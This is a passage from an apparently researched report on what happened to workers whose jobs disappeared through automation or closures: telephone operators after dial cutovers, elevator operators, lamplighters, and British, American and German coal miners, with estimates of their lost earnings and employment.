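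The number of young women working as operators fell by 50 to 80 percent after a cutover. This is more than the drop of a third because it counts everyone of a given age who held the job, including new recruits, and hiring collapsed. Companies also kept some experienced women for the long-distance and enquiry desks. By 1940 only 28 percent of operators in the telephone industry were white, American-born women aged 16 to 25, down from 69 percent in 1920, and the share who were married had risen from 12 to 40 percent.

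The most serious harm was to women who might have stayed operators for good. Operators aged 26 or over were about 7 percentage points less likely to be working at all ten years after the first census. The loss of operating jobs was 12 to 14 points, which suggests that roughly half of the older women who would otherwise have stayed in the job were not working. For operators under 26, the estimated fall in employment was 3 to 4 points, and most of those estimates are too imprecise to rule out no effect.

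These are averages for all operators in cities that converted, including women who kept their jobs and women who would have left anyway. Women who wanted to stay but could not had much larger losses.

Few operators found similar work. A cutover raised the chance of having some other job in the telephone industry by about one percentage point. It raised the chance of operating a switchboard for a different kind of employer by less than half a point, which is too small to distinguish from zero. Many operators did move to switchboards in office buildings or leave work to become wives or mothers, as ETHW describes, but so did operators in cities that had not converted. Cutovers had no measurable effect on whether younger operators married or had children. They may have made older single operators somewhat more likely to marry, though the evidence is weak.

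Operators who stayed in work after a cutover tended to end up in worse-paid occupations than operators in other cities. Feigenbaum and Gross scored each occupation by the median pay of women in it in 1940, which avoids mixing in men's pay. Operators in cities without a cutover ended up in occupations paying 8 percent more than their neighbours' occupations, and a cutover removed between 5 and 6 percentage points of that advantage. Feigenbaum and Gross describe this as displaced operators' scores falling by about 5 percent while those of their peers in other cities rose by 8 percent, which is less exact because the estimates are comparisons with neighbours. Operators in cities with a cutover were also about 10 percentage points more likely to have moved to a lower-paying occupation.

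A former operator who had to start at the bottom of a new occupation may also have earned less than other women in it, so the pay losses could be larger than 5 percent. Without data on yearly earnings, nobody can calculate a discounted loss for operators like the one for mass layoffs.

Operators over 20 were more likely to be living elsewhere ten years later if their city had converted to automatic switching, but the increase was small and uncertain.

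The only direct evidence on the first year after displacement comes from a survey that Ethel Best of the Women's Bureau published in 1933. According to Feigenbaum and Gross, it covered 78 displaced operators in two cities. A year later, 18 were working for the telephone company again, some at exchanges in other cities. Another 33 had jobs elsewhere, including ten in shops, eight in clerical work, seven at private switchboards and four in factories. The remaining 27, about a third, were in neither group. Many had spent time unemployed, and many who found work earned less than before. The telephone companies had asked local businesses to help find them jobs.

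The survey's 78 women in two cities cannot represent the country, and a year is a short period to study. But the survey records spells of unemployment that the census misses, and the lower wages it found are consistent with the fall in occupation scores.

### The young women who came afterwards

After a cutover, one of the most common first jobs for girls leaving school had almost disappeared. Feigenbaum and Gross estimate that the change immediately and permanently eliminated nearly 2 percent of the jobs held by young, white, American-born women in a city. Because several women would have held each job in turn, the change may have closed off a first job for 10 to 15 percent of the generations most affected.

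Employment among white, American-born women aged 16 to 25 did not detectably fall. The share who were working changed by only 0.03 percentage points, and the shares in school or married did not change measurably either. The standard error was 0.43 points, however, so the 95 percent confidence interval runs from a fall of about 0.8 points to a rise of about 0.9. The lost operator jobs equaled 0.66 percent of the group. The best estimate is that other work made up for all of them, but the interval also includes the possibility that it made up for none.

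The evidence on where young women worked makes full replacement more likely. The table shows how many percentage points the share of working women in each occupation changed after a cutover.

| Occupation | All, 16–25 | Aged 16–20 | Aged 21–25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telephone operator | −1.51 | −1.88 | −1.16 |
| Typist, stenographer or secretary | +0.52 | +0.49 | +0.55 |
| Restaurant worker | +0.81 | +1.20 | +0.44 |
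| Beauty parlour worker | +0.12 | +0.12 | +0.11 |
| Average occupation score | −1.0% | −1.9% | −0.2% |

Secretarial and restaurant work together grew by 1.33 points, enough to absorb most of the loss. If would-be operators had entered occupations in proportion to existing employment, secretarial work would have grown by only 0.18 points and restaurant work by 0.06.

The effect on pay depended on age. Women in their early twenties moved into office jobs that paid about as well as operating, while teenagers more often ended up waiting tables. *Automation and the Fate of Young Workers*, Feigenbaum and Gross's Cato Institute summary of an earlier version of their work, reports that after a cutover, working women aged 19 to 22 held jobs with similar pay, while those aged 16 to 18 were more likely to be in worse-paid ones. Later cohorts were therefore affected too, but their average fall of 1 or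 2 percent in occupation score was small compared with what the older incumbents lost.

Feigenbaum and Gross attribute the contrast to the incumbents' occupation-specific skills. This is plausible, but the data do not test it directly. Employers' preferences may also have mattered. Some firms refused to hire married women for clerical jobs, and a 35-year-old operator was more likely to be married than an 18-year-old. Age alone does not seem to explain the contrast, because Feigenbaum and Gross found no fall in employment among later cohorts of women aged 26 to 35. But few women of that age were operators, so a small effect would have been hard to detect.

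### Why employment held up

Feigenbaum and Gross checked whether jobs for young women held up after a cutover because AT&T converted cities that were already growing. They accounted for each city's expected job growth, predicted from its mix of industries, and the results did not change. Marginal workers did not leave the converted cities, since the population there kept growing. Feigenbaum and Gross then tested six explanations for how the other jobs appeared.

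Would-be operators may have found other jobs by accepting less pay. Using the 1940 census, the first to record wages, the economists compared young women's pay in cities that had converted just before 1939 with pay in cities that converted just after. They also compared young women's pay with that of older women and men. None of these comparisons showed a clear fall in young women's pay. But only 72 cutovers were close enough to that date to use, and the estimates cannot rule out a change of 10 percent in either direction. A 10 percent pay cut would have been larger than the fall in displaced operators' occupation scores. The finding on employment is therefore firmer than any claim that later cohorts lost nothing.

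Young white women do not appear to have pushed other people out of secretarial and restaurant jobs, since their share of those jobs did not rise. In particular, the study found no sign that Black women, whom the telephone companies had refused to hire, lost work to would-be operators.

The new jobs do not seem to have come from dialling itself. It required technicians, but nearly all were men, and the number of young women in other telephone jobs or at other firms' switchboards did not rise. Cheaper or better telephone service probably did not help businesses grow and hire either, because telephone companies usually raised their prices after a cutover, and the economists estimate that dialling saved less than an hour and a half a year for each business telephone. Cutovers also did not coincide with the spread of electricity or motor vehicles, judging by the number of electricians, mechanics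 and truck drivers.

Feigenbaum and Gross favour the remaining explanation, that other employers found new uses for young women once the telephone company stopped hiring them. Economists call it reinstatement when automation in one place encourages firms to create new work for people elsewhere. For example, a doctor who had never employed a stenographer might hire one to take patient notes. To look for such changes, Feigenbaum and Gross checked whether jobs in an occupation grew in local industries that had not previously employed anyone in it. Most of the extra secretarial work was in industries that had not employed secretaries in that city before.

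The case for this explanation is reasonable but incomplete. It rests partly on ruling out the alternatives, and the pay test is too imprecise to rule out one of them. The direct evidence covers only secretarial work. Restaurant jobs absorbed more young women, but the economists found no similar spread into new industries there. They suggest that their categories were too broad to detect it, or that ordinary restaurants were hiring more. Clerical work was also expanding nationally. About 20 percent of women working outside farming had white-collar jobs in 1900, and nearly 50 percent did by 1950, so employers may have been short of the workers the telephone companies no longer wanted.

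A cutover was more likely to reduce young women's employment in cities that depended on manufacturing, where most jobs went to men. Their employment also fell after cutovers in the cities that the Depression hit hardest, and it fell more where the slump was worse. The average effect, which was no detectable loss, therefore combines cities where young women readily found other work with cities where many did not.

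## What became of elevator operators and lamplighters?

There is far less evidence on elevator operators and lamplighters than on telephone operators. Census totals, newspaper reports and local histories show roughly how many people did the work and when the jobs disappeared, but not what work those people did next. The United States had about 97,000 elevator operators in 1950 and 37,000 in 1970. New York City once had more than 500 gas lamplighters, and the last two stopped working as lamplighters in 1929. Both trades shrank slowly enough that retirements and ordinary job changes could have absorbed much of the loss. The effect on workers may therefore have been mild, but the totals cannot confirm this.

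### The operator's work

The operator of a hand-controlled elevator opened and closed the doors, set the car's direction and speed with a lever, and judged when to slow down to stop level with the floor. Passengers called out their floors, and the operator announced the firms or departments on each one. Many operators wore military-style uniforms, which were meant to show that they were reliable and well trained, according to the Chemung County Historical Society (2025) in New York State.

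Elevator operators did not take long to train. When New York's operators went on strike in April 1920, a spokesman for the building owners said he could have a replacement ready within several hours. He had an interest in belittling the strikers, and newspapers reported several deaths in elevators run by untrained people. Even so, an elevator operator probably had less occupation-specific skill to lose than an experienced telephone operator. Losing the job would therefore have wasted less training, but the operator also had little to offer another employer.

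Most elevator operators were men before the First World War, and employers recruited women during both wars. In 1917 employers in New York buildings offered women $32.50 to $45 a month for long hours that most labour laws did not cover. About 900 of the 17,000 strikers in 1920 were women. Department stores wanted operators to act as hostesses as much as to run the elevators. Marshall Field's in Chicago sent its "elevator girls" on an eight-week course in dress, make-up and announcing merchandise. Other employers gave the job to people who could not do heavier work, such as injured veterans.

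The mix of workers matters because a disabled man of 55 would have found it much harder to start again than a store hostess of 20. The Census Bureau's historical table of occupations gives only the total number of operators at each census, not their sex, race or age, so it cannot show which kinds of operator were still in the job when the decline began.

### Why push buttons took half a century

Elevator buttons date from 1892, according to a chronology by the elevator engineer Stephen Nichols, reproduced on The Health Care Blog. Early push-button elevators suited only quiet buildings. *The History of Operatorless Elevators*, by the architectural historian Lee Gray, lists eight things a passenger had to do, including opening and closing the doors by hand when entering and leaving. Nobody else could call the car during a trip, and it stopped level with the floor only if it ran slowly. These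 limits were acceptable in a small bank, such as the Second National Bank, which got Chemung County's first automatic elevator in 1919, but not in an office tower at nine in the morning.

Engineers solved these problems separately. In the early 1920s a device called micro-levelling made accurate stops possible at high speed. In 1925 three engineers at Otis, the elevator manufacturer, completed a system called collective control, which registered every call and picked up everyone travelling in the same direction. A car going down from the eighth floor would stop at the fifth and third if people there had pressed "down". Two cars could also share calls.

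Otis made one version mainly for apartment houses, where passengers ran the elevator themselves and still opened the doors by hand. The other version, for busy buildings, had an operator and power-driven doors. The doors opened as the car arrived, the operator closed them with a lever, and the car moved to its next stop. Gray suggests owners may have thought power doors were unsafe without an attendant. Some buildings used operators in the rush hours and push buttons for the rest of the day, which left work for a single part-time operator.

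By the late 1920s, machinery could do nearly all the driving, and operators of modern office elevators mostly looked after the doors and passengers. The number of operators still rose by more than 40 percent between 1930 and 1950. Tall buildings were multiplying, many of them had older equipment, and the job had spread well beyond the skyscraper districts. In 1933 a newspaper in Bloomington, Illinois, estimated that 40 local buildings had operators. From that figure, WGLT's *The up and down lives of Bloomington's indoor chauffeurs* (2024) estimates that there were at least 80 operators.

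Owners already wanted to save the wages. An architectural magazine said in 1926 that an automatic elevator "never loafs in the hallways". The following year J. G. Morgan of Otis told a convention of building managers that running two elevators day and night took four operators, who together earned about $4,000 a year. Saving those wages was a good reason to install push-button elevators in an apartment house. Owners of office buildings had to weigh the saving against delays at the busiest times, when one slow passenger could hold up everyone else.

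Nichols dates automatic doors to 1948 and the first operatorless elevator to 1950, in the Atlantic Refining Building in Dallas. Both dates conflict with Gray's account, in which power doors were on sale and apartment tenants were running their own elevators by the mid-1920s. Nichols's dates probably mark when the equipment could handle office crowds without an attendant.

Passengers then had to trust the automatic elevator. Gizmodo quotes Gray on their first reaction: "People walked in and looked and walked right back out." In 1954 the manufacturer Westinghouse installed a recorded voice in one of the ten automatic elevators at the National Distillers Building in New York. Elevator World's *Talking Elevators* presents this as an attempt to help riders adapt. *Remembering When Driverless Elevators Drew Skepticism*, a radio report for NPR (Henn, 2015), compares this unease with the public's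 doubts about driverless cars.

Fear seems to have been a smaller obstacle than that comparison implies. Tenants had used push buttons in apartment houses for decades, and office workers learned quickly. Elevator World's *Elevator Passenger Transfer Time Study* (1957) describes a thesis by John Persohn, an Otis engineer, who timed the morning rush at a Houston insurance building on 15 days in 1956 and 1957. The cars held 26 people, but with no attendant to direct them, passengers most often boarded in groups of 16 and avoided fuller cars. They got out quickly, and in cars at least half full, the time per passenger per stop was about a third of the figure engineers used for elevators with attendants. The building had been open for four years, so these riders were experienced, and Persohn's figures don't show how people managed in the first months.

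### How fast the jobs went

The Census Bureau's counts show fifty years of growth followed by a decline that began slowly.

| Year | Elevator operators in the United States |
|---|---|
| 1900 | 13,000 |
| 1910 | 25,000 |
| 1920 | 41,000 |
| 1930 | 68,000 |
| 1940 | 87,000 |
| 1950 | 97,000 |
| 1960 | 77,000 |
| 1970 | 37,000 |

The bureau later reclassified occupations, which lowers the 1950 figure to 94,000. The number then fell by about 2 percent a year in the 1950s and 7 percent a year in the 1960s. By the same estimate used for the handloom weavers, deaths and retirements alone would remove roughly 2.5 percent a year, so the national decline of the 1950s could have happened without any dismissals. Deaths and retirements alone cannot explain the decline of the 1960s, but operators also quit for other jobs, and turnover was probably high because the work was poorly paid and took only hours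 to learn. The faster decline could therefore also have happened without large numbers of dismissals.

New York automated its elevators faster. The city had 35,000 operators in 1950 and 10,000 in 1963, a fall of about 9 percent a year, according to Thomas Shortman, a union president who expected the job to vanish there within a decade. His figures appear in Realtime1960s' *Elevator Man Headed for Extinction* (1963), a summary of a news report from that November.

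These are round numbers from a union leader, and they are hard to reconcile with the census. If the national decline was steady during the 1960s, the country had about 63,000 operators in 1963. New York would then account for most of the national loss since 1950, and the rest of the country would have lost only about a tenth of its operators. New York may have been that far ahead, since it had the most to save, or Shortman and the census may have counted different groups of people.

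The Empire State Building's plans are the clearest case of outright displacement. In 1963 it employed 100 operators for 74 elevators. Its managers intended to have 58 automatic elevators running by the end of 1965, at a cost of $2 million, and to recover the money within five years by dismissing 65 operators. If the savings came only from those dismissals, each operator cost the building about $6,000 a year. Morgan's figure in 1927 was about $1,000. Consumer prices rose by only about three-quarters between 1927 and 1963, so the cost of an operator more than tripled in real terms. That increase would have justified expensive equipment in many buildings where it had not been worth buying before.

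### Did the 1945 strike bring automation on?

Popular histories often attribute the switch to automatic elevators to a strike. Gizmodo dates the change to 1945, when New York's operators walked out, kept 1.5 million office workers from their jobs and cost the city $100 million in taxes. In its account, the owners saw how much depended on the operators and turned to machines that could not strike.

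Contemporary reports clearly document the strike itself. Local 32-B, the building workers' union, began in 1934 among operators and other staff. Their wages were low even for the Depression, according to SEIU 32BJ's *Our History*. In May 1945 the union's members voted by 6,780 to 199 to strike, according to Keller (1945) in *Trade Union Notes*, a column in a Trotskyist newspaper. The Timaru Herald's *Liftmen Strike* (1945) reported from New York that about 11,000 operators and maintenance workers left 975 Manhattan office buildings on 24 September, and that people climbed the stairs of the 102-storey Empire State Building. By the fifth day both sides had accepted arbitration, according to the Timaru Herald's *Lift Workers’ Strike* (1945).

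The $100 million figure looks too high. Federal tax collections reportedly fell by $8 million a day, or about $40 million over five working days, and businesses probably paid much of that later.

The link between the 1945 strike and automation is much weaker than the story suggests. New York's operators had struck before, and their trade had survived. In 1936, more than 10,000 workers in 2,500 buildings struck for two weeks, longer than in 1945, before the settlement described in the Otago Daily Times' *Compromise Agreement*. In September 1943, another strike stopped most elevators at Radio City, a group of towers where 27,000 people worked, according to the Dominion's *Skyscraper Liftmen on Strike* (1943). The number of operators in the country kept rising through these strikes and was higher in 1950 than in 1940.

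A New York strike also cannot easily explain why Dallas had operatorless office elevators by 1950 and Houston by 1952. By then manufacturers were offering equipment that worked in crowded buildings, and developers could order it for new buildings without dismissing anybody. Parziale (2021), in a thesis on the strike, links it to the Taft-Hartley Act of 1947, which restricted sympathy strikes. Employers pressed Congress for the act because other workers had refused to cross the operators' picket lines.

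The best support for the popular claim is New York's unusually fast decline after 1950, but high wages and a strong union could have produced the same pattern without the strike. Elevator orders by city for the years just before and after 1945 would be a much better test, because a jump in New York alone would point to the strike. On the present evidence, the strike probably gave some New York owners another reason to automate, but the falling cost of running elevators without operators would have ended the job anyway.

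### Where the operators went

Some elevator operators gradually turned from drivers into concierges who helped passengers find their floors and feel at ease, particularly in department stores and expensive apartment houses. The Health Care Blog describes operators in general this way, but the occupation lost 57,000 jobs in twenty years, according to census counts, and a concierge at every elevator would have cancelled the savings that paid for automatic elevators.

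Operators seem more likely to have moved to another job in the same building. Doormen, porters and cleaners worked for the same employers, and automation added to the doorman's duties. Some apartment houses installed cameras in their new elevators because riders felt unsafe alone in them, and in 1963 a doorman on East 61st Street was watching the screens from the lobby. Local 32B still had 42,801 members in 1976, when few operators remained, according to the Reuther Library's *Local 32B Headquarters, 1954* (2008). The union, which operators had founded, survived the loss of their trade by representing other building workers. But the membership total doesn't show how many of those workers were former operators, or whether dismissed operators received severance pay or had first claim on a porter's job.

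Newspapers have mostly reported on the people who stayed. The Los Angeles Times (1990) found a woman named DeBold still running a hand-operated elevator in a 1929 office building in Long Beach, California, and hoping to continue as long as she could. More than 50 New York buildings still had operators in 2017. At five deep subway stations in Manhattan, the transit authority automated the elevators in the 1970s but kept attendants in them. Many of the attendants were cleaners and maintenance workers who could no longer do their old jobs because of injuries. The authority cut the posts to one per station in the early 2000s, and twice dropped plans to eliminate the remaining posts after residents, politicians or the union objected.

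Such stories give a flattering picture because reporters can easily find an operator who is still at work but can hardly ever find one who was dismissed in 1962. Researchers cannot yet repeat what Feigenbaum and Gross did for telephone operators, because American census records that name individuals stay closed for 72 years and those of 1960 will not open until 2032. The records from 1940 and 1950 are open, but they cover a decade in which the occupation was growing. Social Security earnings files cover the right years, but they list a worker's employer and not the occupation, so researchers cannot use them to tell an operator from a janitor in the same building.

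### The lamplighter's round

A lamplighter walked a fixed route at dusk, lighting lamps with a flame on a long pole, and walked it again at dawn to put them out. To light a gas lamp, he twisted the pole through an opening in the lantern, pulled down a hook and applied the flame. He also carried a ladder for cleaning and repairs. In some towns, lamplighters doubled as night watchmen.

Lamplighting needed many men because each lamp had to be visited twice a day. New York's lamplighters struck on the night of 24 April 1907, leaving 25,000 gas lamps in Manhattan dark, according to the economist Carl Benedikt Frey's *Learning From Automation Anxiety of the Past* (MIT Sloan Management Review). If the city then had about 500 lamplighters, each looked after something like 50 lamps. That agrees with a complaint in the Auckland Sun's *Lamplighters Gone* (1929), a report on the end of the trade in New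 York, that a man could not light 50 lamps at once, so he lit half before the official time and half after it.

Clockwork timers, which gas companies could fit to existing lamps, helped end the daily visits by turning the gas on and off at set hours. London still uses them. Lamplighters there wind each clock about every ten days and reset it by hand when the clocks change, as Londonist's *Romancing The Dark* (2013) describes, and the team gets round all the lamps once a fortnight. A lamp that once needed 28 visits in two weeks now needs one. A town could therefore lose nearly all its lamplighters without switching to electric light.

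Electric lighting, the other change, did not end lamplighters' rounds at first either. New York installed its first electric street lamps in 1880, but somebody still had to switch many of them on one by one. The electricity company did not begin to control lamps together from a substation until 1904, according to a 1924 newspaper article reproduced in Sunday Magazine's *The Descent of Lamp-Lighting* (2024).

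By 1929 one mechanic could light up to 2,000 lamps with a single switch, and lighting was only one of his duties. The switch cut the current to relays that held the lamps off in daytime. If a road crew accidentally cut a control wire, more than a hundred lamps would come on in daylight, and somebody would soon tell the company where the fault was. Ten substations controlled all but about 1,000 of Manhattan's roughly 40,000 street lamps. Half of those 1,000 were in Central Park and ran on clocks that needed winding once a week.

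### What became of the lamplighters

New York's 40,000 gas lamps disappeared in about a dozen years. The Auckland Sun reported that the last two lamplighters handed in their poles in the summer of 1929 and started looking for other work. They had no interest in working in London or Paris, where gas lamps survived, because they no longer trusted the future of gas. The Wall Street crash followed within a few months, and the report does not cover whether they found work.

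Most of their colleagues probably had an easier time, judging by the numbers alone. The trade lost 500 jobs over a dozen years, or about 40 a year, in a city of more than five million people. Some of the men would have retired in that time, and anyone could see the electric lamps going up. The lamplighters had also had a union affiliated with the American Federation of Labor, the country's main association of unions, though the Sun doesn't mention any terms it won for members who lost their work. These facts don't show what a lamplighter of 50 earned afterwards.

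Some men lost their lamplighting work before the occupation disappeared. In his 1924 article, Bertram Reinitz recalled that a man who had mastered the gas pole could once support a large family and even send his eldest son to high school. By 1924, he wrote, the son could light the lamps himself without missing school. In 1929, boys were still switching on the electric lamps in a few streets of the Lower East Side, and they expected to lose that job too once the company connected the lamps to its substations. Reinitz's article was a light magazine piece that gave no wages, but if boys were taking over the remaining rounds, the occupation had stopped supporting a household some years before it disappeared.

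Lamplighting in London shrank but did not disappear. The city began to install electric street lighting in 1878, according to the National Gas Museum's *London's Gas Lamps*. Gas lighting had employed thousands of gas workers and lamplighters, according to the London Museum, which does not count the two separately. Dawn's *Lamplighters keep London's history burning* (2015) reported that British Gas lamplighters still tended 1,500 gas lamps in the city. Their work is mostly cleaning, winding and repairs, including replacing lamps that lorries have hit. Tourists enjoy watching them, which helps explain why articles about the trade are often cheerful.

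Frey writes that lamplighters in Verviers, Belgium, smashed electric lamps when the town announced the switch, because they feared for their jobs. The protest shows what they feared but doesn't establish how much they suffered. The claim that lamplighters moved on without much harm has equally weak support, since the experience of a contented lamplighter who kept his job in London doesn't show what happened to those who left.

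In New York, at least, historians could trace some of the men who lit lamps before electricity took over by linking their records in the 1910, 1920 and 1930 American censuses, which are open and list each person's occupation. This could reveal a large loss of work or status but probably not a small one, because there are only about 500 lamplighters to look for and many would be hard to match.

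## How much did coal miners lose when the pits closed?

British coal miners lost four to six years of their former pay over the fifteen years after they left the pits. Rud and colleagues know of no larger estimate for any group of displaced workers. By comparison, an ordinary mass layoff in the United States cost men about 1.7 years' pay over twenty years. Payroll records give strong evidence on miners' earnings, but there is less evidence on men who dropped off the payrolls, and the evidence on coalfield towns is thin and rather old.

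### The closures

In 1984 the British government announced that it would close 20 pits. According to FREE Policy Briefs' *The Cost of Climate Change Policy*, a summary by Rud and colleagues of their own research, the miners' union called a strike after news of further closures reached the press. The strike lasted nearly a year, and the miners lost. A third of the country's pits closed in 1985 and 1986. Britain had more than 200 working pits at the start of the 1980s and 26 when the government privatised the industry in 1994.

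Coal mining lost more than 200,000 jobs between 1980 and 1994, about 90 percent of its workforce. Employment fell by roughly 15 percent a year, compared with about 9 percent a year for hand weavers when their numbers were falling fastest. Ordinary deaths and retirements could account for only a small part of the loss, so most miners had to find other work or stop working early.

### What miners earned afterwards

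Rud and colleagues followed 2,152 people who had worked full time at a mine and left mining for good between 1979 and 1995. About 94 percent were men. All were between 25 and 55 and had spent at least two years in a row with the same employer. The factory workers in the control group closely resembled them. Shortly before the job losses, the miners earned an average of £355 a week in 2000 prices and the factory workers £353.

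Miners who found another job earned about 40 percent less than the control group at first and still earned about 20 percent less fifteen years later. Their hourly pay fell by the same proportion, so the loss did not come from shorter hours.

The losses are much larger when the average includes people without work. Total earnings were 80 to 90 percent below the control group's in the first year. If those in work earned 60 percent of what they otherwise would have, and miners as a whole earned 10 percent, then about one miner in six was working. Fifteen years after the miners lost their jobs, total earnings were still about 30 percent lower.

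Miners who left around the time of the 1984 strike lost the most. Those who left a few years earlier or later lost less, perhaps because unemployment in Britain was above 10 percent in the mid-1980s. Davis and von Wachter found a similar pattern in American layoffs. Older miners also lost more than younger ones. Whether a miner moved into manufacturing or services made no measurable difference.

The study counts everyone who left mining for good as displaced, including any who quit for a better job, which could make the losses look too small. When Rud and colleagues counted only miners who left as a pit in their county closed, the losses were slightly larger. They were also larger in a comparison with metal smelting workers, who, like miners, had specialised skills, good pay and often remote workplaces.

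The control group probably also makes the estimates conservative. British factories were cutting jobs in the same years, and the study did not require the matched workers to keep theirs, so the miners' losses are measured against men whose own prospects were getting worse.

### Why the estimates run from four years' pay to six

The total loss depends on how the economists treat people who disappear from the payroll survey. They calculated it three ways, all with the 5 percent discount rate that Davis and von Wachter used.

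| Who and what the calculation includes | Discounted loss over 15 years, in years of former pay | Miners' earnings as a share of the control group's |
|---|---|---|
| Only years in which a miner had a payroll job | 3.85 | 64% |
| Miners who returned to a payroll within four years, with zero for years off it | 4.02 | 60% |
| All miners, with zero for years off the payroll | 6.01 | 41% |

The lower estimates leave out miners who never worked again, the group that lost the most. The highest estimate, about £100,000 in 2000 prices, includes everyone but counts some people as earning nothing when they did have earnings. This is because the survey covers only employees whose employers deduct income tax from their wages, so a miner who became a self-employed builder or taxi driver looks the same as one who was out of work.

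Studies of other workers suggest that this error is small. Rud and colleagues cite British research in which counting self-employed people as earning nothing barely changed the estimated cost of losing a job. They also cite a similar check on Swedish data, but they could not run the same check on miners.

Rud and colleagues attribute 64 percent of the highest estimate to lower pay and 36 percent to lack of work. That split probably understates how much lack of work mattered, because the 64 percent (3.85 divided by 6.01) applies the pay cut to every miner, including those who never worked again. The table supports a more even split. Miners with jobs earned 64 percent as much as the control group, and miners as a whole earned 41 percent as much. Since 0.64 × 0.64 is 0.41, miners spent only about 64 percent as much time on a payroll as the control group did, so lower pay and lack of work contributed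 about equally to the loss.

### Lost skill, lost premium or immobility

Rud and colleagues measure the loss but cannot establish its cause. They think the most likely explanation is that miners had to change industry, and usually occupation, and so could no longer use skills that had taken years to learn. But mining also paid more because it was dangerous and the miners had a strong union, so they may have lost extra pay that had little to do with skill.

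In the study, people who switched into mining before 1984 earned 5 to 10 percent more there than their earnings in other jobs would predict. Losing a premium of that size would explain roughly a quarter to a half of the 20 percent gap that remained after fifteen years, but much less of the initial 40 percent gap. The premium may have been higher for men who had spent decades underground, so the true share is uncertain. To the extent that the premium compensated for danger, the lost earnings overstate the harm, because the miners' new jobs were safer.

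Many pits were remote, which made it harder for miners to find work without moving. Hollywood (2002), cited by Rud and colleagues, found that miners moved away less than metalworkers and people in other specialised manual occupations. Older and less educated miners were the least likely to move. Having few local employers can also affect pay. *Trapped or Transferred* (2026), a study of workers who left fossil-fuel jobs, notes that in such regions a small number of firms set wages for people with highly specialised skills, who have few other employers to turn to if they lose their jobs.

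### Hidden unemployment

Many miners who left the payrolls never appeared in the unemployment figures. Rud and colleagues cite a 1999 study by Fieldhouse and Hollywood of people who had been miners in the 1981 census. By 1991 only about 30 percent were working, compared with an average of 50 percent. About half said they were permanently sick or had retired early. This is hidden unemployment, because many of them would probably have been working if the pits had stayed open.

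The census also helps to settle which earnings estimate is more accurate, because it counts self-employed people as working and the payroll survey does not. If most of the missing miners had been running their own businesses, the census would show far more of them in work. In fact, former miners' employment rate was about 60 percent of the average, close to the 64 percent that the payroll data imply. The two figures cover different years and age groups, but they suggest that the discounted loss was closer to six years' pay than to four. The census may understate how many former miners were out of work, because some pits were still open in 1991 and some of the 30 percent were still miners.

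Mining damaged many men's lungs and joints, so a man recorded as sick after his pit closed was not necessarily pretending. A miner could often carry on in a familiar job with a condition that would put off a new employer. Sickness benefit also usually paid more than unemployment benefit and did not require the claimant to look for work, so an older man in poor health with no prospect of a job had good reason to claim it.

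Early retirement is harder to interpret because some men may have been glad to leave the pit with a pension. The study counts their lost wages in full but leaves out the pension and any redundancy payment. Its figure of six years' pay therefore measures lost earnings and overstates miners' loss of income, though the payroll records don't show by how much.

### Coalfield towns and women's work

The closures also hurt people who had never worked in a pit. Shops, restaurants and pubs lost customers when miners lost their wages, according to FREE Policy Briefs. Local unemployment rose, much of it unregistered, and many people moved away. Rud and colleagues cite several studies that found severe and lasting falls in the share of people in coalfield communities who were working or looking for work.

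Average earnings in a town can fall because younger and better-educated people leave, even if nobody who stays becomes poorer. In the British coalfields, older miners with little education were the least likely to leave, so departures probably explain part of the towns' decline. But departures cannot explain the miners' own losses, because the payroll survey follows people wherever they move.

Women made up only about 6 percent of the displaced workers in the study, and their losses did not differ measurably from the men's. More women lost work indirectly. Aragón, Rud and Toews found in 2018 that when mines closed, the number of men in local manufacturing rose and the number of women fell, which suggests that employers hired former miners in place of women. Feigenbaum and Gross found no sign of such crowding out after telephone exchanges were automated. If men displaced women in the coalfields,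 the miners' lost earnings are only part of the cost of the closures.

In 2007, more than twenty years after the strike, former mining communities were still among the poorest in the United Kingdom, according to research by Beatty, Fothergill and Powell that Rud and colleagues cite. This was despite retraining schemes and public investment. The research is too old to show how the coalfields are doing now.

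### American coal workers after 2011

American coal employment peaked at about 99,000 in 2011 and fell by more than half over the next decade, mainly because hydraulic fracturing had made natural gas cheap. In *Transitional Costs and the Decline of Coal* (2025), Colmer, Krause and colleagues used tax and census records to follow about 29,500 people who had worked full time in coal in every year from 2007 to 2011. They compared them with 123,000 other full-time workers, most of whom had never worked in coal, adjusting for age, sex, race, pay, region and time with the employer.

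Between 2012 and 2019, the coal workers lost 1.6 years' worth of their former pay relative to the control group. They worked 0.37 fewer years and earned 17 percent less in each year they worked. The losses grew steadily, with no sign of recovery.

These averages include people who kept their coal jobs, so they understate what displaced workers lost. Coal workers who stayed in the industry earned 12 to 16 percent less per year than the control group, while those who left it earned about 30 percent less in the years they worked. Many who left had no job. Among working-age people who had spent time outside coal, a third went without recorded wages for longer than they worked in any single industry.

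Moving away did not help much. Former coal workers who stayed in their home area earned 30 percent less per year worked, and those who left both the area and the industry earned 34 percent less. This doesn't prove that moving was pointless, because people who move differ from people who stay, but movers should have done noticeably better if distance from jobs were the main obstacle.

Colmer and colleagues conclude that the mismatch between miners' skills and other jobs probably mattered more than location. Their evidence on location is good, but their evidence on skill is weaker because losing a wage premium would produce the same pattern. The coal workers earned about $92,000 on average in 2011, roughly $15,000 more than the control group, although only 7 percent of them had a college degree, compared with 38 percent of the control group. If part of that pay was a premium for working in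 coal, they would have lost it wherever they moved.

Social Security records show a pattern very similar to the hidden unemployment of the British coalfields. The coal workers received Social Security benefits for 0.37 more years than the control group, the same as the working time they lost. For those born in 1960 or later, who were too young for a retirement pension, the increase was 0.20 years, compared with an average of 0.14 years for everyone of that age in the sample. Most of these payments were probably disability benefits. The extra benefits were worth only about 0.08 years of former pay, or 5 percent of the lost earnings.

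The American data also suggest that few former miners turned to self-employment. Coal workers reported self-employment income in 0.29 fewer years than the control group, a drop of about 40 percent relative to the average. If British miners were similar, few of those who disappeared from the payroll survey were running businesses.

### German lignite miners

Employment in Germany's open-pit lignite (brown coal) industry fell from more than 90,000 in 1992 to about 13,000 in 2017. Most people who left in the later years retired early by agreement with their employers. In *The Welfare Costs of Job Loss and Decarbonization*, Haywood, Janser and Koch (2021) used the social security records of nearly 147,000 people who had worked in the industry at some point to estimate how much the average worker would lose if their lignite job ended.

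They did not add up the earnings that displaced workers actually lost, as Rud and colleagues did. Instead, they used the records to estimate how often people lost jobs, how long they took to find new ones and what those jobs paid. They then put these figures into a model of a working life:

Cost of job loss = expected future income with a coal job − expected future income once unemployed

In the model, a coal job is worth €257,000 on average and a former coal worker's prospects are worth €102,000. The difference of €155,000 equals 5.8 years' pay. Former coal workers took about 3.5 years on average to find work outside coal, and their starting pay was 27 percent lower than coal pay.

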